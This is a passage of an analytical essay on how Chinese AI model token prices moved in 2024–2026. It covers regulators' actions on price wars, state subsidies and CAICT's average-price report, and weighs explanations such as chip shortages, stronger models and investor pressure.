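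Xiaomi also said that it could now reuse cached results for 93% of its input. If reusing a token costs a tenth as much as processing a new one, and half the input is reusable, the average input token costs 55% as much as a new one (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). At 93% reuse it costs about 16% as much (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.1), a saving of 70%. On these assumptions, better reuse explains a large price cut but not one of 99%, though Xiaomi's largest cut applied only to certain versions of its service.

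雷 concludes that the price cuts of 2024 depended on subsidies and those of 2026 mainly on cheaper technology, but this does not fully fit either year. DeepSeek's 2024 price came from a new model design. In June 2026, Tencent cut the price of its Hy-MT2-Pro by nearly 70%, and MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 models. ByteDance, after offering rebates on its Coze platform for building AI agents, released a smaller video model, Seedance 2.0 Mini, at 23 yuan per million tokens, half the price of the standard version. Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, also reports that Alibaba sold its newest model, Qwen3.7-Max, at half price for the "618" shopping festival on 18 June. At least this last discount was a promotion rather than the result of lower costs.

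Beijing's city market regulator was policing promotions for the same 618 festival. In May it had warned more than a dozen internet platforms against involution-style competition. On 11 June it summoned Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Xiaohongshu, Jiang (2026) reported that day in *As 618 shopping frenzy grows, Beijing warns e-commerce giants over price tactics*.

Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026) lists the complaints. Taobao had advertised a "10 billion yuan subsidy" without confirming that it had put up the money, and would not disclose how much of the subsidy merchants were paying. Pinduoduo and JD.com could not document similar claims. Douyin had not published the rules of its promotions, and Xiaohongshu had left out the odds of winning its prize draw. The regulator urged all five to shift from subsidies and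 price wars to innovation and service.

None of the complaints concerned AI models, although two of the five companies belonged to groups that were discounting them. ByteDance launched its half-price video model on 15 June, four days after officials reprimanded its subsidiary Douyin, so it probably did not take the summons as a warning against low prices in general.

The complaints also show that officials could most easily act on false claims about subsidies. Such claims break the rules whatever the price, and a regulator can prove them false by asking for receipts. Customers could easily check Alibaba's 50% discount on Qwen3.7-Max, and officials would have found it much harder to prove that the discount was illegal dumping.

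In April, three national agencies, SAMR, the NDRC and the CAC, had also told platform companies to regulate their subsidies, stop malicious price wars and not exaggerate how much they were giving away. The CAC's signature matters because the CAC also registers AI models. It was willing to join a joint warning about prices, but that warning was addressed to platform companies.

Officials' silence on AI pricing in 2026 is harder to explain away than their silence in 2024, because by 2026 they were acting against price wars in several industries, including cars that same month. They may still have believed that AI costs had really fallen, given what DeepSeek and Xiaomi had shown about their methods, but that does little to explain their silence on festival discounts and rebates.

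### Official statements about token prices

SAMR had another opportunity to address model prices on 20 September, when its vice minister Shu Wei described the agency's plans up to 2030. He promised a system of price supervisors, closer oversight of platforms' data and algorithms, and cost investigations and price inspections for companies that disrupt markets with malicious low prices. Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026) reports the briefing at some length but does not mention model prices.

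Other parts of the state did talk about tokens, mostly as something the country should use more of. The National Data Administration gave the token an official Chinese name, *ciyuan*. Its head, Liu Liehong, announced that China was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, compared with 100 billion in early 2024, according to an Economic Daily report carried by the news agency 中評社, *“詞元”重構AI時代商業生態*. The agency reports token use as an achievement, so it has little reason to want tokens to cost more.

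State-owned companies were also selling tokens cheaply. On 27 May, the day of Xiaomi's cut, the overseas edition of the party's newspaper People's Daily, 人民日报 (2026), described the three state telecoms operators' token packages. China Unicom's Shanghai branch offered one-person companies renewals from 1 yuan per million tokens. China Telecom sold households 10 million tokens a month for 9.9 yuan (0.99 yuan per million) and 80 million for 49.9 yuan (0.62 yuan per million). These packages put state companies at the cheap end of the market, although prices for different models are not strictly comparable.

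Shanghai meanwhile subsidised the buyers. The city's commission for the economy and information technology, 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), offered "token vouchers" in its call for applications for 2026, to help businesses pay for using other companies' models through an API. The model and the cloud platform must both belong to companies unrelated to the buyer, so a group cannot collect the subsidy by buying from itself. A voucher that covered half the bill would offset a doubling of token prices.

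Shanghai's vouchers are better evidence of encouragement than the subsidies of 2024, which mostly went to computing, because the vouchers paid for the use of the models whose prices were falling. They do not show that the city wanted a price war, because vouchers help a developer that charges a high price at least as much as one that charges a low price.

### Prices that rose

Some prices rose in 2026. In March, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent raised their cloud prices for AI computing by about 30% within ten days, according to 世界新聞網's *「詞元」搜索量飆18倍 掀算力漲價潮 國產AI「超級底座」發布* (2026). Zhipu's average API price roughly doubled during the year. Moonshot charged slightly more for Kimi K2.6 than for its predecessor. ByteDance prepared a paid version of Doubao for heavy work such as analysing data and generating videos, but kept the basic chatbot free.

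Some providers began to vary prices with demand, as DeepSeek had done in early 2025 when it offered discounts at night. Higher prices at busy times lead customers to move work that can wait, such as summarising a company's archive, to hours when the provider has spare chips. The provider can then serve the same customers with fewer chips.

The most quoted evidence of a general rise comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy. On 23 October 2026, CAICT, an industry alliance and an MIIT laboratory published a report on the performance of token services. According to IT之家's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍,每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026), the report found that the average price in China rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in January to August 2026. The average nearly doubled despite the price cuts of May and June.

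### How to read CAICT's average

CAICT calls its figure a normalised average price. Developers charge separately for input and output, and sometimes for reused text, so an analyst has to combine their rates before comparing them. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) describes this as adjusting for different billing methods. Neither source gives the weights, which can change the result considerably.

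A model's average price per token depends on the assumed ratio of input to output tokens. After May 2024, Alibaba charged 0.5 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens for Qwen-Long. Assuming three input tokens for every output token gives an average of 0.88 yuan per million tokens, while the reverse ratio gives 1.63 yuan. Two analysts using these different ratios could report prices that differ by almost a factor of two, even if the customer's bill had not changed.

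The choice of models matters more. CAICT's 2025 edition covered 42 services on 13 platforms, according to *2025 Large Model Service Performance Report*, a summary by the blog Software Engineering 3.0 Era. By June 2026 its monitoring system followed more than 100 models on over 30 platforms in China and abroad, according to 经济参考报's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026). In May it had also replaced four open-source models with newer versions. The 2026 models were plainly a different group, since about 96% of them could handle texts of at least 200,000 tokens, compared with less than 20% at the end of 2025.

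The average can therefore double without anyone raising a price. If a market has a light model at 2 yuan and a strong one at 20, the simple average is 11. If a developer then adds a flagship at 40 yuan, the average rises to almost 21.

An index that weights prices by use can move the other way. Suppose customers at first split their tokens equally between the two older models and pay 11 yuan on average. After the flagship is released, they send 90% of their tokens to the light model, 8% to the strong one and 2% to the flagship, and their average price falls to 4.2 yuan.

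Cheap Chinese models may have pulled down token prices in the summer of 2026. The research firm Silicon Data publishes a token price index that reflects how much customers use each model, according to DonanımHaber's *AI sektöründe Çin etkisi*. 聯合新聞網's *中國大陸低成本服務引發削價競爭 AI詞元價格跌至歷史新低* reported that the index fell from $2.05 in late May to $0.97 on 31 August, its lowest since it launched in late 2025. Analysts in that article attributed the fall to cheap Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. OpenAI had also lowered two of its prices in July.

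The two measures need not conflict, because Silicon Data's index tracks what buyers worldwide paid through the summer, while CAICT compares Chinese prices across most of a year with those of the previous half-year. Both fit 雷's description of a splitting market, in which ordinary models kept getting cheaper while developers could charge more for models that wrote complicated software or worked through long tasks alone. CAICT's figure is good evidence that the models on sale in China became more expensive on average, but it gives little reason to think that a customer with the same task had to pay twice as much.

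### Why some prices went up

The evidence for scarce computing power is the most direct. Daily token use in China reached about 500 trillion in June 2026, nearly four times the December level. AI agents such as OpenClaw contributed to the rise because they use tokens at each step as they plan, call other programs and check their work. *仅靠模型突破成就不了AI大产业* (朱 and 姜, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions to Kimi on 19 July, after two days of demand had brought its chips close to their limit.

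朱 and 姜, engineers at the China Academy of Industrial Internet, attribute the computing shortage partly to restricted supplies of advanced chips. They also blame computing centres in the wrong places, chips of different makes that are hard to use together, and operators who cared more about building centres than running them. Moonshot could therefore be short of computing power while capacity sat idle elsewhere, as it did in the centres that stood mostly empty in 2024.

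CAICT's speed measurements offer weaker support. The average wait for a model's first token rose from 0.78 seconds in 2025 to 1.26 seconds in August 2026, as one would expect if more requests were sharing each chip. But CAICT attributes the rise to larger models and longer texts as well as heavier use, and the models generated text twice as fast as a year earlier once they started.

The CAICT report attributes the price rises to demand for flagship models outrunning the supply of computing power, not to higher costs in the industry, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸AI大模型服務 揮別價格戰* (2026). IT之家's more detailed summary of the report lacks this explanation, so it may be the newspaper's own. The explanation also conflicts with Economic Daily's, which gave more expensive hardware as one reason for the cloud price rises of March. Both could be true of different products, since higher chip prices affect a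 cloud company that rents out chips sooner than a developer that sells a better model.

If CAICT's average includes the new flagships, better models account for part of the rise almost by definition. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that customers were paying for models that solve more problems. Moonshot's pricing is consistent with this. Media reports put its Kimi K3.1 Pro at about half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which it nearly matched in a test of coding agents. A developer whose model is a near substitute for an expensive American one can charge far more than a developer whose model sorts complaints, and still charge less than the American company.

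Investor pressure is also a plausible reason for the price rises. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) argued that developers could no longer raise money on a good story alone, which hurt those without a parent company most. Zhipu and MiniMax, which had both just gone public while losing money, had the strongest reason to charge more, but they did not behave alike.

| Company | Listed in January 2026 | Summoned on 13 February | Prices in 2026 |
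|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes | No | Average API price roughly doubled |
| MiniMax | Yes | No | Halved the price of M3 in June |
| Moonshot | No | No | Small rise with Kimi K2.6 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Cut V4-Pro by 75% in May |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | Raised cloud computing prices in March, halved the price of Qwen3.7-Max for a festival in June |
| Tencent | No | Yes | Raised cloud computing prices in March, cut Hy-MT2-Pro by nearly 70% in June |
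| ByteDance | No | Yes, through Douyin | Sold a smaller video model at half price in June |

The companies' prices follow the strength of their models and the shortage of chips more closely than pressure from shareholders. Moonshot raised its prices without a recent listing, while MiniMax did not raise its prices even though it had recently listed.

Official pressure is the explanation that fits the price rises worst. The companies SAMR had summoned were among those cutting prices in June, while Zhipu and Moonshot, which it had not summoned, charged more. CAICT also found that prices had risen abroad, where Chinese regulators have no authority. The timing of the cloud price rises does favour this explanation, because Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all raised those prices a month after SAMR told them to avoid cutthroat competition. Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee, welcomed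 those rises as a step away from free offers and towards a sustainable business, but he attributed them to strong demand. A regulator that had quietly arranged them in March would also have had reason to object when two of the three companies discounted their models in June.
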